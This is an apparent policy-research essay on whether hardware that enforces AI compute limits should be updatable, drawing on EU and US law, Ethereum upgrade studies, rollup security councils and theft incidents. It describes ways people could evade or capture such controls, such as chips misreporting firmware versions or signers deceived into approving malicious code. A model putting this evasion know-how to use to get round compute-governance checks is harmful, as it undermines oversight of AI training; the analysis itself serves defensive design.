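Some laws now push makers towards updatable devices. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 covers most products that connect to a device or network, and most of its duties apply from 11 December 2027. Makers must ensure that security updates can fix vulnerabilities, where a product's risk assessment shows that this requirement applies. They must also deal with vulnerabilities without delay during a support period that normally lasts at least five years. A flexHEG's guarantee processor would probably count as a tamper-resistant microprocessor, which the Act lists among the important products that need an outside assessment.

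The maker of an entirely fixed chip would have to justify omitting updates. It could argue that an update mechanism would be more dangerous than the flaws it might repair, but a regulator might not accept this for a complex chip. Even if the regulator did, the maker would still have to deal with any flaw found during the support period, and might have to replace the chips, as Yubico replaced its government tokens. A chip with a fixed boot ROM and updatable firmware should have much less trouble complying.

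Some restraints on the update authority fit the Act badly. A ninety-day wait before every repair is hard to reconcile with the Act's duty to act without delay. Under the Act, many products should also install security updates automatically and let users opt out, but an enforcement device may need to prevent its owner from opting out. The recitals make allowances for professional networks, where an automatic update could interrupt operations, so this conflict may be smaller for chips in data centres.

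The Act requires makers, where technically feasible, to supply security updates separately from updates that change a product's functions. A wallet owner could then refuse a function like Recover and still receive security updates. Those who sign an AI chip's updates could likewise publish security updates separately from rule changes, which would make each easier to review.

US law is stricter about medical devices. Since March 2023, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has applied to new devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The maker must plan how to find and handle vulnerabilities after sale, and must release patches on a regular cycle for known unacceptable vulnerabilities and as soon as possible for critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks. The maker of a connected device whose software nobody can change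 would struggle to meet the patching duty unless the Food and Drug Administration exempted the device. The section might not cover a device that cannot connect to the internet.

Section 524B does not cover AI chips, and neither law specifies who must hold the signing keys. A maker can share them among several parties, as long as those parties can still approve an urgent repair in time.

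## Smart contracts as a large sample of fixed and changeable rules

A public blockchain records every smart contract and every change to one, so researchers can count both the contracts that worked and those that failed. Smart contracts also work much like enforcement devices, since each holds money or other assets and releases them only if a request satisfies the rule in its code. Tegmark and Omohundro present their provable contracts as a generalisation of smart contracts.

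On Ethereum, nobody can edit a contract's code after its author publishes it, so rules are fixed by default. ConsenSys Diligence's *Upgradeability Is a Bug* (2019) argues for keeping them fixed. If somebody offers an investment through a fixed contract, an investor can read the code and accept the offer without trusting the author, who can no longer affect the outcome. If the author could replace the code, the investor would have to trust them.

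### How a fixed address runs replaceable code

Many developers want to be able to repair their contracts, and most of those who do use the proxy pattern. Meisami and Bodell (2023), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Upgradeable Smart Contract Patterns*, describe it as a family of designs that share one basic structure:

1. The developer publishes a logic contract, which contains the rules.
2. The developer publishes another contract, the proxy. It holds the users' money and data, the address of the logic contract, and usually the address of an administrator.
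3. When a user sends a request to the proxy, the proxy fetches the code at the stored address and runs it on its own money and data.
4. To change the rules, the administrator publishes a new logic contract and stores its address in the proxy, which accepts a new address only from the administrator.

Users keep the same address and balance and may not notice that the rules have changed. The proxy resembles a boot ROM that starts whatever firmware an authorized person has signed, and the administrator is an update authority. Some proxies, called forwarders, have a permanent logic address, and developers use them to make cheap copies of a contract.

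In one popular design, the logic contract contains the code that performs upgrades, so every new version has to include it. A version without that code makes the contract fixed forever. *Immutable in Principle, Upgradeable by Design* (Qasse, Hamdaqa and Jónsson, 2024) points out that developers can use this to give up the power to upgrade. Doing so is much like making the irreversible promises that Dalrymple wants for AI chips. Developers can also lose the power to upgrade by accident. *Characterizing Ethereum Upgradable Smart Contracts and Their Security Implications* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) warns that one upgrade to an address with no code would permanently disable such a contract, and reports 118 contracts that someone could have permanently disabled.

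### How many contracts can change, and how many have

Only a small share of contracts can be upgraded. *A Large-Scale Exploratory Study on the Proxy Pattern in Ethereum* (Ebrahimi, Adams and colleagues, 2025) examined the 50.8 million contracts on Ethereum up to September 2022. It classed 14.2 per cent as proxies and found that about a third of proxies allow upgrades, so roughly 4.6 per cent of all contracts are upgradeable. Qasse and colleagues put the share at 3 per cent of 44 million contracts.

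But the upgradeable minority holds a lot of money. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) estimates that contracts subject to an administrator's key hold about 2.5 million ether, Ethereum's currency, and about $200 billion in other digital assets. The ether figure may be too high because it includes contracts whose logs show only a change of owner, and an owner cannot always replace the code.

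Estimates of how many upgradeable contracts have ever changed differ by a factor of thirty. Qasse and colleagues searched contracts' logs for nine kinds of upgrade announcement. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying the Characteristics for Smart Contract Upgrades*, looked up the logic address each proxy had stored at different times. Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of Upgrades*, traced the code that contracts had run on Ethereum and BSC, another large blockchain.

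| Source | Contracts that the researchers checked for upgrades | Ever upgraded |
|---|---|---|
| Qasse and colleagues | 1.3 million upgradeable proxies | 4,397 (0.34%) |
| Liu and colleagues | 32,186 proxies with published source code | 583 (1.81%) |
| Wang and colleagues | 830,387 upgradeable contracts that had run code from more than one address | 83,085 (10%) |

Much of the difference comes from which contracts the researchers counted. Qasse and colleagues report that about 90 per cent of contracts had only one transaction, usually the one that created them, and there is little reason to upgrade a contract that nobody uses. Wang and colleagues left out contracts that had run code from only one address. This removed many unused contracts, but it also removed contracts in regular use whose code had never changed, so 10 per cent is probably too high an estimate of the share of all contracts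 that are upgradeable. Detection errors also matter. When Meisami and Bodell checked the contracts that a popular analysis tool had flagged as upgradeable proxies, about 70 per cent were false alarms.

An AI chip in daily use resembles an active contract more than an abandoned one. More than half of the contracts in Wang and colleagues' data that follow the most common proxy standard had changed at least once. The 0.34 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to how often a chip's rules would need changing.

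Most upgrades did not repair anything. Liu and colleagues had three people label each upgrade by hand, with a fourth to settle disagreements. Each upgrade could have several labels, and 93 per cent improved usability, mostly by adding or changing functions, while 25 per cent fixed a bug and 26 per cent improved security. Qasse and colleagues compared versions automatically and counted a repair whenever a security scanner's warning disappeared. By that method, 22.8 per cent of the changes with published source code fixed a vulnerability. Scanners raise false alarms, but the two methods give similar results.

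An enforcement device needs fewer new features than a financial service does. If its signers approved only repairs, they might make about a quarter as many updates as the developers of a typical contract, and so have fewer chances to make mistakes.

### Who can change them

Many upgradeable systems can be changed with a single private key. This was true of 3,558 (48 per cent) of 7,470 such systems in use on Ethereum between September 2020 and July 2021. Another 13 per cent used a recognised type of wallet that needs several signatures. The rest relied on votes by token holders or on arrangements too unusual to classify automatically. The 13 per cent figure may overstate how often control was shared, because the blockchain records how many keys a wallet requires but not how many people hold them.

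Li and colleagues found a few contracts (15) whose upgrade function did not properly check who was using it, so anyone might have been able to take them over.

Changes can be hard to notice even when the records are public. Most people look up a contract on a block explorer, a website that displays the contract's current code. Wang and colleagues found that the main explorers for Ethereum and BSC failed to recognise 64,273 of the 83,085 upgraded contracts as upgraded and displayed the wrong code for 319. One proxy stored a decoy address where the explorer would look and kept the real address elsewhere. An AI chip could mislead inspectors in the same way if it reported its firmware version from a place that the firmware can write to. This is why Caliptra's boot code measures each version before running it.

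### What went wrong in upgrades

Wang and colleagues collected 37 incidents from four public databases, involving more than $400 million. They sorted the causes into four groups.

| Group | Incidents | What went wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious code injection | 14 | Somebody installed code that takes users' money | Radiant, a lending service, lost about $58 million |
| Flawed business logic | 12 | The new version contained a programming error | One wrong character let almost anyone create SafeMoon tokens, at a cost of about $8 million |
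| Collision | 7 | The new version did not fit the stored data or other contracts | An upgrade froze about $110 million in Aave, another lending service, for a week |
| Improper initialisation | 4 | A starting value was missing, or the wrong person could set it | Ronin Bridge lost about $12 million after an upgrade left a value at zero |

They divide the groups further into eight types. Initialisation can fail in the logic contract, in the proxy or in a variable that an upgrade adds. Collisions can involve stored data, the commands that other contracts rely on, or the short codes that identify functions, although no known incident came from a collision between these codes. Malicious code and flawed logic are one type each.

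The 14 malicious upgrades cost $115 million. Radiant and Meerkat Finance, a service that lost about $32 million, account for roughly three-quarters of that. In most cases somebody had stolen the administrator's keys. Radiant required several signatures, but the attackers had compromised several keys, as one would expect from the beta-factor model. Insiders caused Meerkat's loss, and in two other cases the malicious change passed a vote. At Wilder World, the attacker used a compromised contract with authority over others to change eight of them.

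The incidents only go up to October 2024. In February 2025, attackers tricked the signers of a wallet belonging to the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit into replacing the wallet's code, and stole about $1.5 billion. This malicious upgrade cost more than ten times as much as the 14 earlier ones combined. Elem and Talmon's finding that a few incidents cause most losses seems to hold for attacks that capture the authority to update a contract too.

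These counts give a very rough value for c, the yearly chance of capture in the loss model. Many contracts share the same sequence of code versions, so Wang and colleagues' 83,085 upgraded contracts amount to only 20,902 separate sequences. Fourteen malicious upgrades in about three and a half years would be 0.02 per cent a year per sequence. Most of these systems probably hold too little money to attract a capable thief. If only 1,000 of them were worth attacking, the rate would be about 0.4 per cent, closer to the model's example value of 1 per cent. The authority over every large AI chip would be a far more attractive target than any of these systems.

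### Repairs that cause new failures

Most of the other 23 incidents began with mistakes, although Wang and colleagues suspect that some were deliberate. In April 2024 a thief exploited a bug in Pike Finance, which moves money between blockchains, and took about $300,000. As Liu and colleagues describe, the developers upgraded the contract to fix the bug, but the new code rearranged the stored data, so the contract could no longer find the value recording that its setup was complete. Another attacker used this flaw to gain administrator powers, installed a malicious version of the contract and took $1.6 million.

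The loss model left out this kind of failure because it assumed that patches only repair. Suppose an updatable device receives u updates a year, each with a chance b of adding a serious flaw that stays open for the patching time r. The expected loss then rises by

u × b × h × r

units a year. Take twelve updates a year, a 2 per cent chance that each adds a flaw, and the earlier values of h = 10 and r = 0.25. The extra loss is 0.6 units a year, and the break-even harm of a capture falls from 375 to 315. If the signers made only three updates a year, it would be 360. On these numbers, faulty patches weaken the case for updatable devices only a little, but the 2 per cent is an example and not a measurement.

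Some upgrades also fail in simple ways. Wang and colleagues counted 97 upgrades that pointed a contract to an address with no code to run, and 47 that set the address to zero. Another 1,867 returned a contract to a logic address it had used before, which can bring back old flaws. An ordinary proxy has no rollback protection.

Upgrading a contract can break fixed contracts that depend on it. Liu and colleagues found 4,334 changes that removed or altered a command that other software might use, but only 584 of nearly 13 million transactions failed as a result. In one case, a fixed contract kept sending a command in its old form after the upgraded contract began requiring an extra value. Nobody could correct the fixed contract, so users could no longer deposit money through it unless the upgraded one accepted the old command again. An AI chip with a fixed blocking circuit and an updatable checker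 would have the same dependency, because every new checker would have to communicate with the circuit exactly as the circuit was built to.

### When fixed code failed

The most famous failure of fixed code involved The DAO, an investment fund that ran on an Ethereum smart contract and held about 14 per cent of all ether. In June 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in the contract and took ether worth over $60 million, according to *USCSA* (2025). Nobody could correct the code, but the fund's rules stopped the attacker from withdrawing the ether for several weeks, which gave everyone else time to respond. In July, most of the people running Ethereum's computers installed new software that moved the ether to a contract from which investors could reclaim it. Others refused on principle and continued the old ledger as Ethereum Classic.

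The DAO's contract was therefore fixed only as long as the ledger's operators chose to leave it alone. They acted as an update authority that nobody had designed, with no list of members and no required number of votes. A rule burned into an AI chip would be harder to overrule than the DAO's code because it has no underlying ledger that others could change.

A company called Parity made shared wallets that required several owners' signatures. Each wallet was a small contract that borrowed most of its code from one shared library at a permanent address. Nobody had completed the library's setup, so in November 2017 a user was able to become its owner and destroy it, which the user said was an accident. The wallets held about $155 million and no longer had the code to release it. A proposal to restore the library by changing Ethereum itself failed to win enough support, and the money is still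 there.

Wang and colleagues include this incident among the 37 upgrade failures, along with an earlier theft of about $34 million from Parity wallets. Yet the wallets themselves could not be upgraded. If their owners had been able to point them to a new copy of the library, they could have recovered the $155 million. The Parity incidents and the temporary freeze at Aave make up well over half of the $400 million, so that total greatly overstates the losses caused by contracts being changeable.

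Balancer, a trading service, had tried a compromise. Its administrators could pause many of its trading pools in an emergency, but this power expired after a set period so that users would not have to trust them forever. In November 2025 an attacker exploited a rounding error in some of the pools and took more than $100 million across several blockchains. The administrators paused the pools they still could, but their power to pause many others had expired, so they could not stop the attacker from emptying those.

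Balancer's designers assumed that a contract becomes safer the longer it survives. Wang and colleagues similarly observe that attackers tend to find flaws in fixed contracts soon after publication. But some of Balancer's pools had been running for years, and several security companies had reviewed the code. If an AI chip's emergency powers expired on a schedule, the designer would be relying on all the serious flaws being found before the deadline. That is risky because better search tools appear every few months, as the run of Lean flaws in 2026 showed.

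Other fixed code has lasted well. Version 2 of Uniswap, an exchange that has held billions of dollars, has run since 2020 with core code that nobody can replace. Token holders can switch on a fee for the exchange, but the code limits how large it can be. The developers released later versions at new addresses and let users choose whether to move. Voluntary migration would not work for an AI chip, because its owner might prefer to stay with the faulty version.

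The total losses do not show which kind of failure is worse. Parity's frozen wallets cost more than all 14 malicious upgrades in Wang and colleagues' collection, but Bybit's loss was several times larger than the losses at the DAO, Parity and Balancer combined. Liu and colleagues studied 42 contracts that lost more than $2 billion in 27 attacks, and found that 15 were upgradeable proxies whose developers could easily have installed a patch but did not do so in time. Being able to repair a contract helps only if someone finds the flaw before an attacker does, or if the attack is slow enough for a repair to limit the damage.

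### Who is responsible when nobody has control

Removing the update authority can also change what the law covers. Tornado Cash is a set of smart contracts that mix deposits from many people, so that observers cannot easily match a withdrawal to a deposit. In 2020 its developers permanently gave up the power to change the contracts that hold the money. North Korean hackers were among the later users of these contracts, and in 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, which made it illegal for Americans to use.

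Six Tornado Cash users sued the US Treasury for putting the service on its sanctions list. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers. The law allowed it to block property in which a foreign person or organisation had an interest, but the judges held that Tornado Cash's unchangeable contracts were not property, because nobody could own them, control them or prevent others from using them. Their reasoning did not extend to contracts that somebody could still change. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the list in March 2025.

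Giving up control of the contracts did more to protect them from sanctions than to protect their developers from criminal liability. A Dutch court convicted one developer, Alexey Pertsev, of money laundering in May 2024 and rejected the argument that the software operated without him. In August 2025 a US jury convicted another, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on two more serious charges.

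An AI chip is a physical object with an owner, so a government could still seize it or forbid its use. The ruling matters for hardware because it connects control to legal orders. A court can compel whoever holds a signing key to update a rule, but it cannot usefully order anyone to change a rule that is burned into the chip, even if that rule turns out to be dangerous. The maker would still have other duties, such as those under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act.

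### Differences between contracts and chips

Anyone can copy a smart contract's code and the data it holds, then test an attack in private until it works. A successful thief is paid at once and may remain anonymous. Flaws in contracts are therefore probably found sooner than equally serious flaws in a chip, and a yearly rate taken from contracts may be too high for f in the loss model. But a company that could train a forbidden model might gain far more than most thieves, and it could fund a longer search.

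Thefts from contracts are also easy to notice, since the money is gone and the ledger records where it went. A chip that undercounts operations may leave no such trace. So databases of contract failures probably include most of the large ones, but a similar database for AI chips could miss the most successful evasions, including those by a captured authority that exempts its own data centres.

Nobody can physically tamper with a smart contract, because thousands of computers run the same code and reject any result that differs. An AI chip runs alone, in a building its owner controls. The record of smart contracts therefore covers only coding errors and misused keys, and leaves out physical tampering, one of the main ways a fixed chip could fail.

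Developers also choose whether to make a contract upgradeable. Those with complicated products and large sums at stake may be more likely to want to be able to repair their contracts, and complicated products have more bugs. Even a complete list of losses would not show whether upgradeable contracts fail more often because people can change them or because they were harder to write. To separate these causes, researchers would have to compare fixed and upgradeable versions of similar contracts holding similar amounts of money.

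## Waiting periods and approval councils in practice

Rollups, the networks built on Ethereum that Buterin modelled, probably have the best public record of how councils and waiting periods work together. Users who object to a coming change can withdraw their money to Ethereum before it takes effect. L2BEAT's stages grade rollups partly by how much time users get to withdraw and how many people it would take to block those withdrawals.

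### What L2BEAT requires

L2BEAT requires a Stage 0 rollup to publish its data and have a proper proof system, but the rollup's operators can change it at any time. At Stages 1 and 2, L2BEAT limits who can change a rollup and how quickly.

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Council | At least 8 members, 75 per cent of whom must approve | Optional |
| Notice before a change | 7 days, unless the council makes the change | 30 days, unless the contracts have detected a bug |
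| When the council may act at once | Whenever enough members agree | Only on errors that the contracts can detect |
| Time to challenge a false report | 5 days | 7 days |

If one company holds several keys, L2BEAT counts them as a single member. According to the documentation for Base, a rollup run by the exchange Coinbase, the council must also include enough outsiders to block a decision. In a council of eight, six must approve, so at least three must be outsiders.

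The last row of the table applies to optimistic rollups, which accept each report unless somebody proves it wrong within a set period. L2BEAT's *Stage 1 update* lowered the minimum period for Stage 1 rollups from seven days to five in April 2026. The new minimum gives a defender one day to outbid an attacker who bribes Ethereum's operators to ignore the challenge, and allows four more days for network failures, eight times the longest failure that Buterin thinks likely. Stage 2 rollups must also withstand an attack by a majority of Ethereum's operators. The remaining operators would need about six days to notice the attack and switch to a separate version of the ledger, so the Stage 2 minimum is still seven days.

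A high threshold can make a council less safe if the council has to act to prevent a theft. L2BEAT's *Stages update* describes a weakness in one rollup's design from June 2024. The OP Foundation could have proposed a false result, and at least ten of the council's thirteen members would have had to agree to reverse it. By bribing four members to do nothing, the Foundation could have taken all the money. If all thirteen had been required to agree, one bribe would have been enough. L2BEAT now requires that, apart from bugs, nobody can block withdrawals forever or force through a false one without compromising at least 75 per cent of the council.

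In late 2025, L2BEAT's *Stage 1 requirements update* proposed that this guarantee should hold even if the council never acts again. Starknet, for example, relied on any three of its twelve council members to take over if its operator failed. But those members would have needed a lot of computing equipment, and nobody had specified how a blocked user should contact them. One respondent argued that such a strict test belonged in Stage 2.

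Few networks reach the higher stages. The cryptocurrency publication Bankless reported in August 2025 that of 136 projects L2BEAT had reviewed, 26 still counted as Ethereum networks of this type and 8 had reached Stage 1. L2BEAT's April 2026 update lists five optimistic rollups at Stage 1: Arbitrum One, Base, OP Mainnet, Ink and Unichain. In *Which Ethereum L2s are Stage 1 or Stage 2 rollups?*, Seidl (2026) wrote in May that only a handful of networks had reached Stage 1 and very few had reached Stage 2.

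Aztec, a privacy-focused rollup, has reached Stage 2. The Defiant's *Aztec Reaches L2Beat Stage 2 After Governance Revokes Rollup Contract Ownership* reports that a vote in June 2026 removed all power to change the rollup's contract. Users can still withdraw if the operators stop cooperating. Earlier that month, someone took about $2.1 million from a contract left over from an Aztec product that had closed three years before. The new rollup uses different code, but if someone finds a similar flaw in it, nobody will be able to repair the contract.

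### The Arbitrum council

Holders of the ARB token can vote on changes to the Arbitrum One network. *The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO* also lets a council of twelve change the network. Token holders elect six members each year for two-year terms. A candidate first needs support from 0.1 per cent of the eligible tokens, and then the Arbitrum Foundation checks for legal problems. The final vote lasts three weeks, and votes cast after the first week count for less the later they arrive.

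The constitution recommends that no more than three members come from one organisation, because four could block any decision. Elections used to take place every six months. Frisson, in *Constitutional AIP: Security Council Election Process Improvements* (2025), proposed longer terms because voters and candidates were getting tired of the frequent elections. In *Security Council Members*, Arbitrum asks members to live in different time zones, keep a hardware wallet for council business only, and take part in security drills.

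| Route | Approval needed | Wait after approval |
|---|---|---|
| Token vote on a software change | A majority, with at least 150 to 450 million tokens voting for or abstaining | About 18 days |
| Ordinary council action | 9 of 12 members | About 18 days |
| Emergency council action | 9 of 12 members | None |

Users who want to leave must start a withdrawal in the first eight of the eighteen days. The approved change then takes about a week to pass from Arbitrum to Ethereum, and users get three more days to collect their money. Under an earlier version of the rules, the whole process took about thirteen days and users had only two days to start a withdrawal, according to a proposal on the voting site Tally.

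The same proposal describes a flaw in the old thresholds. Seven of the twelve members could approve an ordinary change, but it took nine to stop a malicious one with the emergency power. If seven members agreed on a bad change, only five were left to oppose it, too few to use that power. Ordinary changes now need nine signatures too.

### The freeze of April 2026

In April 2026 a thief stole about $292 million from Kelp DAO, a cryptocurrency service, and left some of it on Arbitrum. Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) describes how the council temporarily replaced a contract on Ethereum with a version that could send transactions in another user's name. The council used it to move 30,766 ether out of the thief's account, then restored the original contract. The ether was worth $71 million, according to The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp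 DAO exploit* (2026). Only a further decision by Arbitrum's governance can release the money.

Nine of the twelve members voted for the freeze, according to Traders Union's *Arbitrum locks more than 30,000 ETH stolen from Kelp DAO*, so it passed with the minimum number of votes. Griff Green, one of the members, described "countless hours of technical, practical, ethical, and political debate". A token-holder vote would have taken weeks, and the thief could have moved the money in minutes.

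The constitution reserves emergency powers for a "true security emergency", such as a critical vulnerability that could compromise an Arbitrum chain. In this case Arbitrum seems to have been working normally. People who replied to the council's report mostly welcomed the freeze, but several objected that the council had never published criteria for using this power. One of them, Robby Greenfield, pointed out that the council could impersonate any address in the same way.

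The council must publish an explanation after each emergency action, and token holders can vote to reduce its powers. But emergency and non-emergency actions require the same number of signatures, nine, and the signers decide what counts as an emergency. The waiting period therefore restrains token voters and an honest council, but it would not restrain nine members who had decided to misuse their power.

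### Approvals obtained by borrowing or deception

Beanstalk, a service that issued a cryptocurrency intended to be worth one dollar, gave people votes in proportion to their deposits. An emergency rule let a two-thirds majority put a proposal into effect once it was a day old. In April 2022 an attacker borrowed about $1 billion for the length of a single transaction and deposited it, and so gained more than two-thirds of the votes. The attacker used them to pass a proposal that handed over everyone's deposits, then repaid the loan. Beanstalk lost about $182 million.

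Any wait between the vote and its effect would have defeated this attack, because the attacker needed the deposits back to repay the loan within the same transaction. A higher voting threshold would only have required a larger loan. The proposal had already been public for a day, but nobody stopped it, so publishing a change is not enough unless somebody has the job of reading it. Arbitrum records each voter's token balance before voting starts, so a loan that lasts for one transaction provides no votes.

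**Radiant Capital** required signatures from three of eleven people to change its lending contracts. In October 2024, attackers who had infected several developers' computers made the screens show routine transactions while sending different ones to the hardware wallets. The signers unknowingly approved these with valid signatures, which immediately gave the attackers control of the contracts.

Bybit's signers made the same mistake in February 2025, but the attackers had altered the website of Safe, the wallet software that Bybit used, rather than the signers' own computers. The site displayed an ordinary transfer while the signers approved new code for the wallet. The hardware wallets did not show in readable terms what the request would do.

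| Case | Would a longer wait have helped? | A higher threshold? | An independent check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beanstalk | Yes, even an hour after the vote | No | Yes, if somebody had examined the proposal during the day it was public |
| Radiant | Yes, if other signers were watching for changes | Partly, since the attackers would have had to infect more computers | Yes, on a clean computer |
| Bybit | Yes, if it applied to changes in the wallet's code | Probably not, because the signers relied on the same website | Yes, with software unconnected to Safe |

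Greenfield traces the Kelp DAO theft to a different kind of failure, in a network that verifies messages for a bridge (a system that moves assets between blockchains). If he is right, software gave the false approval, so more human signers would not have helped. A second, independent verifier might have caught it, and a delay on unusually large withdrawals would have given people time to notice. Kelp DAO and LayerZero, the company that provided the bridge, disagree about who was responsible.

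People who sign firmware for AI chips could be deceived in the same way as Bybit's signers. It is hard to tell what a compiled program does by reading it, so each signer approves a fingerprint of the file. If all five signers get the fingerprint from the same server, an attacker who controls that server can deceive all of them. To avoid this, each signer can compile the published source code on a separate computer and compare the results. This works only if the manufacturer ensures that the same source always produces exactly the same file.

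This check would catch a file that does not match its source, but it would miss a harmful change in the source itself. To catch such a change, some signers need their own staff who can understand the code that counts operations.

### When nobody can leave

Even when only money is at stake, leaving is harder than the stage rules suggest. *Beyond Stage 2*, a paper posted on a forum for Ethereum developers, points out that a Stage 2 rollup may still block users or shut down after thirty days' notice. Users can avoid losses only by withdrawing in time, and some have money in applications that they cannot leave quickly.

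The owner of an AI chip has much less chance of escaping a rule change. A data-centre company can read about a new rule ninety days before it takes effect, but it cannot withdraw its chips from the rule, and anyone who buys them will be subject to the same change. The company could move its work to other hardware, but if one authority controls all large AI chips, the rule changes everywhere on the same day. Chips outside the scheme would provide a way out, but they would also let a developer escape the safety rule.

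If a captured authority removes the limit on training runs, members of the public who might be harmed by the resulting models cannot protect themselves by selling anything. They need somebody to stop the change before it takes effect.

Aztec's *Transfer Rollup Ownership to a Gating Contract* argues that delays exist to let users leave, so a permanent guarantee that they can leave would allow shorter delays. The nearest equivalent for chip owners is a baseline, since a company whose runs all fall within it needs little advance notice. The baseline does not help the public when an update loosens the rule.

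For everyone else, the wait is useful only if somebody can veto the change during it. A designer can calculate the minimum wait as L2BEAT calculated its challenge period, by adding up the time each step of a response takes. Suppose outside experts need fourteen days to compile and examine new firmware, and the people with a veto need four days to meet and three more to decide. The wait must then be at least 21 days, plus a margin for holidays and deliberate obstruction. A seven-day wait would stop almost no attacks, because it would end before the experts had finished their examination, and it would still delay every repair.

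### Who could hold the veto

The people who can veto a change must not be the people who approved it. Arbitrum's old thresholds failed because the same people held both roles, and a second vote among an AI chip's seven signers would fail for the same reason. Choosing different people is not enough if they work for the same governments as the approvers or rely on the same reviewers.

A separate council could have only the power to veto. ENS, a service that gives Ethereum addresses readable names, has a council that can stop a harmful proposal after voters approve it. The council cannot propose or amend anything, and its authority is temporary. If thieves captured a similar council for AI chips, they could block changes to the safety rule but could not loosen it or shut the chips down. The rule would stay fixed until the chips' owners or governments replaced the council.

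Who should sit on an approval council depends on which changes it is meant to stop. Chip owners have good reason to examine an update that would restrict their work, but many would welcome one that raised the limit. Public safety institutes have the opposite incentive. Owners could therefore have a veto over new restrictions, and safety institutes could have one over new permissions. The chip can apply this rule when an update changes a number, but both groups would need a veto over a new checker.

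A veto over restrictions would also let owners block necessary ones. If a model trained with 10^25 operations turned out to be dangerous, companies that wanted to train similar models could stop the signers from lowering the limit. A designer who worries more about this than about unfair restrictions could give owners only a baseline, without a veto. Giving governments the veto is no safer if one of them benefits from a flaw, as in the flexHEG design where a state with a secret bypass can veto the fix.

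If any one member of a veto council can block a change, one corrupt member can obstruct repairs. Requiring four of seven members to block a change makes this much less likely, but a bad change then goes through if four members fail to act. Silence counts as consent in a veto council, so an attacker would choose a week when several members were away.

Optimism, the project behind OP Mainnet, partly addresses the problem of absent council members with a module that lets the council remove inactive members while keeping the 75 per cent threshold, which Lewellen describes in a guide for the security company OpenZeppelin. A similar module would help the signers of an AI chip when one of them goes bankrupt or loses a key. It would also give attackers another way to capture the council, because they could get honest members removed by stopping them from showing that they are active.

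### Repairs that cannot wait

A veto can delay an urgent repair longer than the waiting period does. Arbitrum lets nine council members skip the waiting period in an emergency. If an AI chip had the same exception, the emergency threshold would in effect apply to every update, because a captured group would call every change an emergency.

At Stage 2, L2BEAT allows immediate action only when the contracts themselves can detect the error. Its example is the rollup Polygon zkEVM, which enters an emergency mode if someone submits two valid proofs that give different results for the same transactions. Both results cannot be right, so the contract can establish that the proof system is faulty without relying on human judgment.

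An AI chip with two independent checkers could use a similar test. If one checker accepts a proof and the other rejects it, the chip could let the signers replace a checker without waiting. But the disagreement does not show which checker is wrong, or whether the replacement is better. Two sound checkers can also disagree about an unusual proof, and anyone who knew of such a proof could use it to let the signers skip the waiting period at any time. An error in the specification would never let them skip it, because both checkers use the same specification.

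For flaws that the chip cannot detect, the signers could install a provisional repair immediately. The chip would revert to the old version after thirty days if the veto council objected. A malicious repair could still do thirty days of damage, so the fast route should probably be limited to repairs that tighten the rules without violating a baseline.

The chip must also be able to return to the old firmware, so a provisional repair must not raise the minimum version number in the fuses until the thirty days have passed. During that time, an owner could try to reinstall the old firmware to exploit the original flaw, so the chip must accept it only with a signed veto from the council.
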